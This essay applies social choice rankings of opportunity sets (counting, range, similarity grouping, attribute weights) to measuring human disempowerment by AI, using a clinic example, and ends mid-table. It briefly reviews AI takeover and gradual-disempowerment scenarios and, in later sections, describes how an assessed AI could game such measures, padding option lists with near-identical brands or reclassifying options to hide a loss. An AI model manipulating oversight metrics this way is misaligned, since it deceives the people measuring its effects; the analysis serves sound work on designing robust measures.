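# Measuring human disempowerment by AI with axiomatic rankings of opportunity sets

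## Opportunity sets and the loss of human power to AI

Human disempowerment by artificial intelligence (AI) is a loss of people's ability to determine outcomes as AI systems decide for them or leave them less to decide. It can happen to a person, an organisation or humanity as a whole. Detecting it and tracking how far it has gone requires a measure of how much power people hold, but AI research has no agreed measure. Social choice theory, the branch of economics that derives rankings and voting rules from explicit principles, has an older body of work that seems suited to this purpose. Since the 1980s, researchers in the field have used axioms to derive rankings of sets of options by how much freedom they give a person.

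### Sudden and gradual disempowerment

In the best-known scenario, a sudden AI takeover, AI systems seize power and people lose theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three things this could mean. AI systems might dominate people, which for Bales means holding illegitimate power over them. They might incapacitate people, who could then no longer find food and shelter, form friendships or otherwise build a decent life. Or they might disenfranchise humanity, so that no human process, democratic or dictatorial, still shapes the direction of civilisation. Someone always loses out under domination, but one party can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing out. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and leaves other people healthier. AI systems could therefore become far more capable without harming anyone, so a measure of disempowerment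 has to look at what people can do.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower route that involves no seizure of power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today both because people influence them explicitly, through means such as voting and consumer choice, and because these systems need people to run. A state that depends on its citizens' labour and taxes, for example, has reason to keep their support. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Losing influence in one domain also weakens it in others, since economic power shapes politics and culture. At the end of this process people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks,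 from absolute disempowerment, where they also lose the means to meet their own needs.

Whether any of this will happen is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios, points out that such accounts openly or tacitly assume uninterrupted technological progress. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions to machines does little by itself to show that people have lost power, because people often delegate decisions and keep ways of taking them back. Under their definition, disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way of taking those decisions back.

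### Why welfare does not measure it

Economists usually judge a person's situation by what the person ends up with. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, shows what this leaves out with the example of Jill, a graduate who would most like to be a civil engineer. In one world she chooses engineering from many attractive careers, and in another it is the only career open to her. The usual evaluation treats the two worlds as equal because Jill becomes an engineer in both. Foster also imagines a government functionary who chooses for her. If the functionary happens to pick the job she would have picked, Jill is well served, but no one could tell from her salary or working conditions that she hadn't made the decision herself.

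The same gap can exist for a whole population. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people could remain numerous and materially prosperous while permanently losing influence over civilisation's direction, so health and income statistics might look excellent throughout. Asking people whether they are content does not help much in detecting this loss either. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with the AI assistant Claude and found that users approved more than usual of those that could distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions.

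Control comes closer to what is at stake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even long discussions of losing control to AI rarely define control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. If an AI system picks a person's goals and then serves that person perfectly in pursuing them, the person meets only half of this definition.

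### Ranking opportunity sets

An opportunity set is a set of options from which a person can choose exactly one. Jill's opportunity set is the list of careers open to her. A freedom ranking is a relation between such sets, where A ≽ B means that A gives at least as much freedom as B. Foster requires that every set give at least as much freedom as itself, and that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. He does not require the ranking to be complete, so it may leave some pairs of sets unranked, which is different from ranking them as equal.

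The most basic example is set inclusion, under which A gives at least as much freedom as B if A contains every option in B. Few people would dispute these rankings, but inclusion leaves many pairs of sets unranked. Three options form seven nonempty sets, which make 21 pairs. Inclusion ranks 12 of these pairs and leaves nine unranked, including every pair of sets of equal size.

Ranking more pairs of opportunity sets requires more assumptions, which this literature states as axioms, general conditions that a ranking must meet. Monotonicity requires that adding an option never reduce freedom. Strict monotonicity requires that it always increase freedom, which is much harder to accept because freedom must then rise even when nobody would ever take the new option. A characterisation theorem shows that exactly one ranking meets a given list of axioms. In 1990, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng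 Xu proved the most discussed of these theorems, which shows that only the ranking by number of options meets their three axioms. Such theorems are attractive because they make disagreement precise. Anyone who finds the ranking absurd has to reject at least one of the axioms, and can go through them to see which.

The rankings also depend on who chooses. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, take someone who prefers x to y and ask how this person would rank {x, y} against {x}. If the person chooses and cares only about the result, the two sets are equally good. If the person also values having a choice, {x, y} is better. If a random device chooses, {x, y} is worse, because the device might pick y. Freedom rankings assume that the person chooses, which may not hold when an AI system sometimes chooses instead.

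### One patient in three situations

A small example shows where the measures disagree. A patient currently prefers a drug to surgery or waiting. In Before, the patient can choose any of the three. In Copies, an AI system has taken control of what the clinic offers, and it offers only five brands of the drug. In Override, the clinic offers all three treatments, but half the time the AI system ignores the patient's choice and assigns one of the three at random, with equal probability.

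| Situation | On offer | If the patient asks for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Before | surgery, drug, waiting | the patient gets the drug |
| Copies | five brands of the drug | the patient gets the brand they name |
| Override | surgery, drug, waiting | drug with probability 2/3, surgery 1/6, waiting 1/6 |

The figure of 2/3 is the half of cases in which the system obeys plus the third of the other half in which the lottery lands on the drug. Copies is as good as Before if one looks only at the treatment received, and Override is as good as Before if one looks only at the treatments on offer. Foster's discussion of compromised choices covers both kinds of interference. He calls it agenda manipulation when options are removed beforehand, and choice manipulation when someone else makes the choice. He also describes preference manipulation, in which someone distorts what the chooser wants. The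 example leaves that out, since the patient's present liking for the drug is genuine throughout.

AI researchers would describe the patient in terms from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. A state describes the situation at one moment, here the patient's condition and the treatments still available. An action is something an agent can do in a state, such as asking for the drug. The state and action together determine the probability of each next state. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each possible action, in each state. A reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the value of a policy is the sum of rewards the agent can expect from it, usually with later rewards counting for less. Researchers call this arrangement a Markov decision process.

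*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) applies this vocabulary to a person who takes advice from an AI system. The person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they had intended. Override has the same form, with ε = 1/2 and a lottery in place of the advice.

Oberman also connects power to opportunity sets. Each policy produces a pattern of future states and actions, and the set of all patterns that a person acting alone could produce from a given starting point works like one very large opportunity set. One starting point gives at least as much power as another if its set contains the other's. Its set contains the other's exactly when it lets the person attain at least as much value under every possible way of assigning rewards. Like inclusion among sets of treatments, this order is incomplete. Oberman gives the example of a wealthy person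 who cannot leave the house and a poor one who can go anywhere, each of whom may have an advantage that the other lacks. Turning the order into a single number for everyone requires something more, such as a utility function.

### Measuring power without knowing what people want

Ranking opportunity sets by inclusion or by counting options requires no information about anyone's wishes, which is a large advantage for a measure meant to apply to millions of people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a measure of human power from axioms and avoids relying on people's actual goals because those goals change, observers cannot reliably identify them, and predictions of them stay uncertain. If an AI system had to work out what the patient wants before judging the patient's power, it could get the wishes wrong and so also misjudge the power.

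The possibility that AI could disempower people by changing what they want is another reason to compare opportunity sets without relying on current preferences. Suppose an AI system talks a patient out of any interest in surgery and then removes surgery from the patient's list of options. A measure based on the patient's new preferences would show no loss, but set inclusion still ranks the shorter list below the original.

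However, Foster finds ranking by inclusion severely incomplete and ranking by counting profoundly arbitrary, which he considers a strong reason to bring back some information about desirability. Losing options is also only part of what people mean by disempowerment. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, someone short of time asks an AI system to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the draft fails to reflect what the person thinks. The person could have written a faithful comment and can still write the next one, so their options have not shrunk. Sharma and colleagues still count the episode as disempowering because their definition concerns what happens to a user rather than the user's capacities.

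### Four choices behind every measure

Anyone who builds a measure on option sets has to decide what counts as an option, whose preferences count, how to account for the behaviour of other agents, and what baseline to measure the loss from. Much of the disagreement between existing measures comes from these choices.

The five brands in Copies are five options to whoever keeps the clinic's stock list, but arguably one option to a doctor. The count also depends on whether options are actions or outcomes. In Override, the patient can still ask for any of the three treatments, so all three actions remain available, but the patient can no longer be sure of any outcome. Heitzig and Potham work with outcomes. They represent a goal as a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they want, so the number of goals within a person's reach depends on how finely the model divides the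 world into states. The patient can reach more goals in a model that records the brand on the packet than in one that records only the treatment.

Foster sorts the rankings by whether they use no preferences, a single preference ordering, or several orderings that the person might turn out to have. If only the patient's present preference counts, the patient loses nothing in Copies, because the drug is still available. If the patient might later want surgery, the loss is considerable. Oberman needs a single utility function to quantify the loss, and uses the one the person had before the AI system arrived. Otherwise, a system that changed what people want could also change the standard used to judge it.

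What a person can bring about depends on what everyone else does. Oberman defines power as what a person can guarantee whatever the adviser says. He ties this to the republican conception of freedom, on which being subject to someone's arbitrary will is a loss even if they never exercise it. Heitzig and Potham instead model how others are likely to behave and work with expected results. The two approaches give different results in Override. Someone who trusts the description of the lottery will expect the drug two times out of three, while someone who allows for the worst the system could do in its half of the cases can count on it only one time out of two.

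The choice of baseline can turn a loss into a gain. If the clinic had offered only waiting before the AI system arrived, the five brands in Copies would be the patient's first chance of treatment, and most people would call that an improvement. Oberman compares a person's actual prospects with what they could have attained without any AI system, but concedes that unassisted skill fades with disuse, so after some years the comparison is with abilities the person no longer has. Whether there is a loss also depends on whose control is being assessed. Chin and colleagues insist that control is relative to who holds it and at what level. A clinic that hands its treatment decisions to an AI system may tighten its own control over costs while its patients lose control over their treatment. In the example, the person is always the patient and the baseline is always Before.

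## Counting options

The simplest way to compare opportunity sets without knowing what anyone wants is to count the options in each. The patient has three options in Before, five in Copies and three in Override. By this measure, the patient has the most freedom in Copies, and as much in Override as in Before. Both results look wrong, although each of the three axioms behind counting looks reasonable.

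The idea of measuring freedom by counting options is older than the axioms. Barberà and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosopher Hillel Steiner to measure a person's freedom as the share of actions on a fixed list that the person is free to take. As long as the list stays the same, this share ranks situations exactly as counting the available actions does. In 1982 Peter Jones and Robert Sugden introduced the "principle of no choice", under which someone with only one option has no choice, whatever that option is. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), unaware of the earlier work, combined the same principle with two other axioms in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*.

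### Three axioms and a proof

Let A and B be nonempty sets of options from a finite stock. A ≻ B means that A gives strictly more freedom than B, and A ~ B means that they give the same amount. The axioms are:

- Anonymity: {x} ~ {y} for all options x and y. If neither set offers a choice, it makes no difference which option each contains.
- Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different. Two options offer some choice and one offers none. Pattanaik and Xu assume this only for the step from one option to two.
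- Independence: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets, or removing one they share, leaves their ranking as it was.

The theorem is that the only transitive relation meeting all three axioms is the counting ranking, on which A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B. It is easy to check that counting meets the axioms, since all single-option sets have the same size, two is more than one, and adding an option to both sets raises both counts by one. Proving that no other transitive relation meets them is harder.

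Sets of equal size must tie, even if they share no options, as with {surgery, drug} and {waiting, physiotherapy}. Anonymity gives {surgery} ~ {waiting}, and adding the drug to both sides gives {surgery, drug} ~ {waiting, drug}. Anonymity also gives {drug} ~ {physiotherapy}, and adding waiting to both sides gives {waiting, drug} ~ {waiting, physiotherapy}. By transitivity, {surgery, drug} ~ {waiting, physiotherapy}.

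The same argument works for sets of any size. Suppose all sets of n options tie, and let A and B be two sets of n + 1 options each. If A and B share an option, removing it leaves two sets of n options, which tie, and independence preserves the tie when the option is added back. If A and B share nothing, replacing one option in A with one from B gives a new set that shares at least one option with each. The new set therefore ties with both A and B, so A ~ B.

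Larger sets must also rank above smaller ones. Let g be an option outside A and f an option in A. Strict monotonicity gives {f, g} ≻ {f}. Adding the rest of A to both sides, one option at a time, gives A ∪ {g} ≻ A, so every added option increases freedom. Suppose A has more options than B. Some subset of A has as many options as B and ties with it, and adding the remaining options of A gives A ≻ B, which completes the proof. Although no axiom requires the ranking to be complete, counting ranks every pair of sets.

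The same steps lead from the axioms to the odd verdict on Copies. A set of three brands of the drug ties with the set containing surgery, the drug and waiting because both have three options. Each further brand adds freedom, so five brands rank above the three treatments. To reach this verdict, one need only agree that a patient who can have only surgery is exactly as free as one who can have only a particular brand, that adding a second brand to the first gives a little more freedom, and that options shared by two sets don't affect how they rank against each other.

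### Which axiom does the work

Foster weakens the axioms in turn to find out which of them is responsible. Strict monotonicity is an obvious candidate, and the weak version allows a second option to leave freedom unchanged. Independence says that two sets keep their ranking when the same option is added to both or removed from both, and the part about removal is open to doubt. Suppose that one clinic's list of treatments gives the patient more freedom than another's, and both clinics then add a treatment so good that the other options hardly matter. The two lists might now give equal freedom. Full independence rules this out, because removing the new treatment from two tied lists would have to leave them tied. Foster therefore also considers a version that covers adding options but not removing them. If anonymity is kept, the results are as follows.

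| Monotonicity | Independence | Rankings that meet the axioms |
|---|---|---|
| strict | adding and removing | counting |
| weak | adding and removing | counting, or a tie between all sets |
| strict | adding only | counting up to a ceiling of two or more |
| weak | adding only | counting up to any ceiling |

Replacing strict monotonicity with weak monotonicity allows only one ranking besides counting. This is the trivial ranking, which is useless as a measure because it ranks everyone as equally free. All pairs tie with each other, and so do all single options, so either every pair ranks above every single option or every pair ties with every single option. If pairs rank higher, strict monotonicity still holds and the ranking must count options. If they tie, independence extends the tie to sets of every size, which gives the trivial ranking.

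Weaker independence also allows rankings with a ceiling k, which compare min(|A|, k) with min(|B|, k), where |A| is the number of options in A. Freedom grows with each option up to the kth, then stops. It can't start growing again, because if a set of four options ties with a set of three, adding one more option to each shows that five tie with four, and so on upwards. A ceiling makes sense to someone who thinks that the hundredth career adds nothing to Jill's freedom. It does not help with the patient, because Copies ties with Before if the ceiling is three or less and ranks higher than Before if the ceiling is above three.

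The remaining axiom, anonymity, treats options as interchangeable, and Foster identifies it as the key to counting. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees 2004) supports this diagnosis by deriving counting without independence. It keeps anonymity, applies strict monotonicity to sets of every size and considers the case in which all options differ equally from one another. Adding x to a set then gives as much freedom as adding y, so swapping options one at a time can turn any set into any other of the same size without changing how much freedom it gives.

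If options aren't interchangeable, they might have different weights. Foster suggests adding up the weights of the options in a set instead of counting them. Barberà and colleagues report a theorem by Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy that derives such weights for a society with scarce resources. The theorem assumes that a set always gives more freedom than any smaller set it contains, and that reallocating options between people cannot make everyone freer. But weights alone can still misrank the patient's options. If surgery has weight 3, the drug 2 and waiting 1, Before scores 6, while five brands that each have the drug's weight score 10. The weights would also have to reflect how similar the options are.

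### Options nobody would choose

The best-known objection to anonymity is an example from the economist Amartya Sen, quoted by Barberà and colleagues. Someone wants to walk home from the office. In one case they may hop home on one leg but not walk, and in the other they may walk but not hop. Under anonymity, the two cases offer equal freedom, which Sen finds absurd. The example also counts against strict monotonicity, because permission to hop adds nothing worth having for someone who can already walk.

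A natural repair is to count an extra option only if it might matter to someone. Jones and Sugden tried something similar, calling an option significant in a set if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would strictly prefer it to everything else there. Adding a significant option should then increase freedom, and adding an insignificant one should leave it unchanged. They proved that no transitive ranking can satisfy both requirements and the principle of no choice if there are options x and y such that every reasonable person prefers x to y. In Sen's example of the walker, suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Walking is then significant in {walk, hop}, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}. Hopping is insignificant in that set, so {walk, hop} ~ {walk}. The principle of no choice gives {hop} ~ {walk}, so by transitivity {walk, hop} would have to rank strictly above itself.

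Defenders of counting answer that Sen's objection concerns the value of freedom, not its extent. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, separates the two and presents counting as a measure of extent. Van Hees holds that preferences affect how valuable a person's freedom is but have no place in the definition of freedom. On this view, the person who may only hop and the person who may only walk are equally free, though the walker's freedom is worth more to the walker.

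The political philosopher Ian Carter makes the fullest case for measuring how much freedom people have separately from how good their options are. In *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), an interview by Costella, Carter argues that freedom has non-specific value, which is value simply as freedom, beyond the value of being free to do any particular thing. One reason, given in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), is that people cannot foresee what they will want, so having more freedom is in their interest even when they don't know which parts of it they will use. If freedom has this kind of value, the total amount a person has matters. A measure that scored people as freer when their options were better would not show this amount, because it would only restate the value of the particular options.

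Other philosophers resist the argument. Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka conclude that talk of overall freedom is redundant, since the value of specific freedoms already covers everything that matters. Carter replies that this is true of measures based on value, but that they have considered no other kind. Sugden agrees that freedom has something like non-specific value but denies that anyone can measure it, because every way of measuring action depends on some evaluative standpoint. Carter answers that the definition of a measure can be free of evaluative terms even if the measure was chosen for ethical reasons.

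This answer supports the general idea of a value-free measure more than it supports counting. Carter's own measure rests on the physical dimensions of the actions open to a person, and Carter told Costella that the formal literature sometimes starts from axioms that its authors find self-evident but that he has reasons to doubt. Shnayderman (2016), in *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity*, adds that a measure has to accommodate a judgement shared by supporters and opponents of value-free measures, that a more diverse set of freedoms offers more freedom overall, other things being equal. A bare count can't do this because it ignores how diverse the options are.

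Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle" in the paper that derived it, and van Hees reports that they regarded their theorem as a sort of impossibility result, a sign that at least one of the axioms had to be dropped. Their candidate was independence, because it ignores how similar the options are. Foster's results suggest that this is only part of the answer, since weakening independence still leaves a rule that counts options, but only up to a maximum.

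Foster offers a more limited defence of counting. If a measurer really cannot tell options apart, there is little reason to object that counting ignores their quality, because any better measure would need information the measurer lacks. If the person's preferences are known, supporters of anonymity have to explain why a measure should ignore them. Someone tracking the effects of AI on millions of people falls between these cases. Heitzig and Potham's reasons for not relying on people's goals apply here, and they also explain the appeal of counting the states an agent can reach, as some measures in reinforcement learning do. But a measurer who does not know what patients prefer can still learn from the clinic's records that all five brands contain the same drug. Anonymity requires a measure to ignore this fact as well as the patients' preferences.

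### When more options are worse

Every version of the theorem assumes that an extra option does no harm, but in many economic models it can make a person worse off. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, review several reasons why a person might prefer a smaller set. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation, someone who intends to choose x would rather not be offered the tempting y, because resisting it takes effort. This person ranks the sets {x} ≻ {x, y} ≻ {y}. In Sarver's model, people want fewer options because they fear regretting the one they pick. In Ortoleva's model, they want fewer because working out which option is best takes effort. Arlegi and colleagues also cite experimental and empirical studies in which people preferred to restrict their own options.

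Their own model concerns options that a person cannot compare even when choosing between them. Their example is Sophie, from the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a prisoner in Auschwitz who must decide which of her two children will live. She would very likely have preferred not to have the choice. In this ranking, {x} and {y} are each better than {x, y}, which neither temptation nor regret explains.

*Ranking opportunity sets, averaging versus preference for freedom* (Potoms and Lauwers, 2013) drops monotonicity and assumes that if x is better than y, the pair {x, y} ranks strictly between {x} and {y}. Together with the paper's other axioms, this leads to averaging rules. When two sets have equally good best options, these rules rank the set with fewer inferior options higher. For a patient who likes the drug best, a clinic that offered only the drug would rank above Before, so the AI system could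 raise the patient's score by withdrawing surgery and waiting. Copies would also rank above Before, provided the patient doesn't mind which brand they get. This is a worse measure of disempowerment than counting, which would lower the patient's score from three to one if the clinic offered only the drug.

Distinguishing freedom from wellbeing answers much of this case. Arlegi and colleagues model the discomfort of facing certain options but give freedom of choice no value of its own. A person can be less comfortable with a larger set and still have more power to decide what happens. It also matters who removes the options. A patient who asks the clinic to stop offering a tempting but useless treatment has exercised control over their care, whereas a patient whose AI system removes it without being asked has not, even if both end up with the same options and feel equally relieved.

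Limited attention is harder to dismiss in this way. A patient can hardly choose an option they would never notice among several hundred, and a long list may lead them to pick something they did not want. For someone who makes mistakes when choosing, there may be a best menu size, beyond which more options reduce what they can reliably achieve.

Sugden raises a different problem, which Barberà and colleagues trace to John Stuart Mill's view that making choices develops a person's faculties. Choosing between three treatments with no clear winner may take a lot of thought. If the clinic adds a fourth that is obviously better, the patient no longer has to think about the choice. Anyone who values freedom because it exercises judgement would have to say that the patient has lost some freedom, even though the other three treatments are still available.

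### Five brands and an ignored choice

Override keeps its score of three because the clinic still lists three treatments. Foster notes an objection by Walter Bossert that explains why this score is misleading. Pattanaik and Xu assume that there is no uncertainty and that people fully control their choices, so an option nobody picked cannot come about by accident. In Override, a patient who asks for the drug gets surgery one time in six. Since choosing a treatment does not ensure getting it, the patient does not have an opportunity set in the theorem's sense.

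An extension that Foster sketches for another purpose could reflect the loss. It lets an option belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1. Foster conjectures that suitable versions of the three axioms, with continuity, would then lead to a sum of f(v) over all options, where v is the option's degree of membership and f is an increasing function with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Suppose v is the highest probability with which the patient can bring about a treatment, although Foster does not interpret it as a probability. In Before, v is 1 for each treatment and the total is 3. In Override, v is 2/3 for each, so the total falls to 2 if f(v) = v. Any other increasing f also gives a total below 3. The score for Copies remains 5, since the patient can still be sure of getting whichever brand they name.

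Counting also requires a list of separate options, which many choices don't offer. Any range of doses of the drug, however narrow, contains infinitely many possible doses, so a count cannot rank one range against another. Pattanaik and Xu later extended their approach to infinite sets, as Barberà and colleagues describe. One ranking that fits the new axioms compares sets by volume, which for a range of doses is its length. But length depends on the scale. The range from 1 to 10 milligrams is shorter than the range from 10 to 20, but longer on a scale where each doubling of the dose counts equally.

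Whoever writes the list of options controls the count. If a regulator required the clinic to keep at least three options open to every patient, the AI system could meet the requirement by stocking three brands of the drug, even after withdrawing the options of surgery and waiting.

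## Similar and different options

Van Hees traces the standard counterexample to counting to Pattanaik and Xu themselves. Anonymity implies that someone who can travel only by train is as free as someone who can travel only in a blue car. Independence implies that adding a red car to both sets preserves the tie, so {train, red car} gives exactly as much freedom as {blue car, red car}. Most people would say that a train and a car offer more choice than two cars that differ only in colour.

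Anyone who counts options must first decide which to list separately, and then treats all differences between the listed options as equally large. Van Hees shows that counting satisfies a version of independence that accounts for how far apart options are only if all pairs of options are equally far apart. Anyone who scores Copies at five therefore assumes that two brands of a drug differ as much as a drug and an operation.

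Merging the brands into one entry before counting would give a better answer for Copies, but someone would still have to decide beforehand which options are similar enough to merge. Several rules instead start from an explicit judgement of similarity and derive the ranking from it. These rules rest on the assumption that diversity matters to freedom, which van Hees notes that Carter disputes.

### The range of the options

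Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, represents each option as a point whose coordinates measure its characteristics. The range of a set is its convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its points. A new option increases freedom if it lies outside the existing range and makes no difference if it lies inside. Klemisch-Ahlert also assumes that shifting a whole set, or reflecting it along one dimension, leaves freedom unchanged. It follows that set A gives at least as much freedom as set B exactly when shifts and reflections can fit B's range inside A's. Many pairs stay unranked because neither range fits inside the other, as with a long, narrow range and a short, wide one.

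The results depend heavily on which characteristics the measurer picks. On a single scale of invasiveness, the drug lies between waiting and surgery, so an AI system could withdraw it without reducing the patient's range, even though it is the treatment the patient wants. With speed of relief as a second characteristic, the three treatments might form a triangle, and losing the drug would shrink the range to a line. Five brands with identical clinical characteristics occupy a single point, so the rule ranks Copies below Before. But if the measurer also records the tablets' taste, and taste varies only among the brands, neither range fits inside the other and the rule cannot rank the two situations.

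Klemisch-Ahlert accepts that options inside the range add no freedom and gives free speech as an example, since the most extreme opinions people may express largely determine how free their speech is. Van Hees finds this odd because, on a left-right scale, people who may express only the two extremes would have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express everything in between. They would even have more freedom of speech than people in a country that bans only extreme right-wing opinions.

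Klemisch-Ahlert also combines range with counting. If range comes first and counting only breaks ties, Before still ranks above Copies. If counting comes first, Copies again ranks above Before. If both criteria have to agree, the two situations are unranked.

### Groups of similar options

Pattanaik and Xu returned to the problem in *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000) with a rule that requires only a judgment of whether each pair of options is similar. The rule divides each set into the fewest possible groups whose options are all similar to one another, then ranks sets by their number of groups. For example, a set of two cars has one group, while a set containing a car and a train has two.

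*Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) restates a theorem that characterises this rule with three axioms. The first is anonymity, as before. The second replaces strict monotonicity and concerns adding an option to a single group: diversity stays the same if the new option is similar to every member, and rises if it differs from at least one. The third replaces independence and concerns combining sets. If A is at least as diverse as B, and C and D are single groups, then A and C together must be at least as diverse as B and D together, provided that adding C to A increases the number of groups.

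The rule uses the smallest number of groups because similarity does not always carry over from one pair to the next. A dose of 10 milligrams may be similar to 12, and 12 to 14, although 10 and 14 are not similar. The three doses then form two groups, with 12 in either one, so adding 12 to a choice between 10 and 14 does not increase freedom. Grouping also helps with continuous ranges, which contain infinitely many options. If doses up to 2 milligrams apart are similar, the range from 10 to 20 milligrams divides into five groups. The theorem, however, covers only a finite set of possible options.

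The rule has only two levels of similarity, so it cannot measure how different two options are. Van Hees points out that, under this rule, a choice between a blue train and a red bus offers as much freedom as a choice between a blue train and a glass of red wine.

### The most dissimilar pair

*Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) allows for degrees of difference without measuring them. Its rule needs only an ordering of pairs of options from most to least dissimilar. Many biologists would accept that a bee differs more from a chimpanzee than a salmon does from a trout, but few would say that it differs exactly twice as much. Doctors could probably order pairs of treatments in the same way.

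The only transitive ranking that satisfies the following three axioms compares sets by their most dissimilar pair. The first axiom is that two-option sets rank by how dissimilar their options are. The second is that adding an option never reduces diversity. The third implies, for example, that a set at least as diverse as {x, y}, {x, z} and {y, z} is also at least as diverse as {x, y, z}. Repeating this step shows that a pair is at least as diverse as any set, however large, that contains no more dissimilar pair.

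In Bervoets and Gravel's example, the options are walking, cycling, driving and taking the train, and walking and the train are the most dissimilar pair. Under the basic rule, those two alone count as no less diverse than all four, which Bervoets and Gravel concede is counterintuitive. Using the next most dissimilar pairs to break ties would rank all four higher, but a set without the most dissimilar pair would still rank below that pair alone. In the clinic, if surgery and waiting are the most dissimilar treatments, the AI system can again withdraw the drug without making the set of options count as less diverse under the basic rule.

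### Adding up attributes

A rule that lets many small differences outweigh one large difference needs numbers. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, give each attribute a weight and score a set by adding up the weights of all the attributes that at least one of its options has:

v(S) = the sum of λ(a) over every attribute a found in S,

where λ(a) is the weight of attribute a. Each attribute counts once, however many options share it. Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, a later survey chapter, illustrate this with whales, rhinoceroses and sharks. If being a mammal is the only shared attribute that matters, whales and sharks together are worth the sum of their separate values, while whales and rhinos are worth that sum minus the weight of "mammal".

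The weights below are invented to show how the rule works for the patient. The drug in Before comes in one brand.

| Attribute | Options that have it | Weight | Before | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| treats the illness now | surgery, every brand | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| involves an operation | surgery | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| contains the drug's active ingredient | every brand | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| postpones treatment | waiting | 50 | 50 | 0 |
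| features of a particular brand | one brand each | 1 each | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | | | **120** | **54** |

With these weights, every option scores 50 on its own, as anonymity requires, but the rule does not guarantee this. With other weights, a patient whose only option is surgery might score higher than one whose only option is to wait, although neither has a choice.

An option adds less when similar options are already available. If surgery is withdrawn from Before, which also offers waiting and the drug, the patient loses 20 points. If the drug had already been withdrawn, leaving only waiting as the alternative, the patient would lose 50. This seems right for a gradual loss of options, because losing the last treatment matters more than losing one of several.

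The drawback of this rule is how much information it requires. A set of n options has up to 2ⁿ − 1 possible attributes, one for each group of one or more options. With surgery, waiting and five brands, that makes 127 possible attributes, but only 21 pairs of options. Nehring and Puppe show that the value of each option and the dissimilarity between each pair are sometimes enough, for example when any two attributes are either nested or have no options in common, as in the table. Each new option then adds value equal to its dissimilarity from the most similar option already in the set. If the set starts with waiting, worth 50, surgery adds 50, and the drug then adds 20 because its dissimilarity from surgery is 20. Pairwise information is not always enough when each pair of treatments shares something that the third lacks.

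Small differences can also add up. Each extra brand adds one point, so a clinic with 72 brands and nothing else would score 121, one more than Before. Setting the weight of brand features to zero prevents this, but assumes that no difference between brands matters to anyone.

Adding brands can also hide the other treatments. To account for limited attention, Nehring and Puppe suggest scoring a set by the expected diversity of a random sample from it. Suppose the clinic keeps surgery and waiting but lists 98 brands of the drug. The score of the full list rises from 120 to 217, but a patient who looks at three entries at random, with repeats possible, has only a 3% chance of seeing surgery. The expected score of what the patient sees is about 54, compared with 92 for three random looks at the list in Before. This version of the rule is not monotonic, but it detects a loss that the other rules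 miss.

### Who judges similarity

All these rules take the similarity judgement as given. Bossert and colleagues suggest basing it on objective judgement or social norms rather than individual opinions. To decide whether two political parties are similar, for example, one could compare their policies on tax, education and defence. Someone still has to choose those issues and decide how large a difference makes two parties dissimilar.

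If the AI system under assessment makes these choices, it can improve its score without giving anyone more freedom. It could split similar options into separate groups. Classing all five brands as dissimilar, for example, would restore the score of five for Copies. The system could also hide a loss by lumping different options together. If it put surgery and the drug in one group called "active treatment", Before would have two groups, and withdrawing surgery would leave the score at two.

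This can happen without anyone intending it. A designer might have the system learn which treatments are similar from clinical records, where surgery and the drug look alike because patients survive equally long after either. For the patient, though, surgery means a stay in hospital, while the drug means taking a tablet every day. A system built to improve survival is especially likely to treat the two as interchangeable, because this difference doesn't affect its task.

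An independent body could set the categories before the system arrives and keep them fixed, so that reclassifying options could not hide a loss. It could also compare situations under several reasonable classifications and report a loss only if it appears under all of them. The loss from Before to Copies would easily pass this test. If the three treatments are all dissimilar, Copies can outrank Before under the grouping rule only if the brands fall into at least four groups, a classification hardly any doctor would accept.

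But public categories can be wrong for a particular person. If only one of the five brands is lactose-free, treating all five as one option would hide the loss of the only brand that a patient who cannot tolerate lactose can take. A measure could make an exception for such patients, but it would then need information about individuals, which counting was supposed to avoid. Measures of empowerment face a related problem, because their results depend on how the modeller divides the world into states.

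### The patient's three situations again

Now suppose that the brands are clinically identical, that each treatment is described by its invasiveness and speed of relief, and that surgery and waiting are the least similar pair. The rules then give these results.

| Rule | Information needed | Before | Copies | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | numbers for each option's characteristics | a triangle | a point | a triangle |
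| Groups | similar or not, for each pair | 3 | 1 | 3 |
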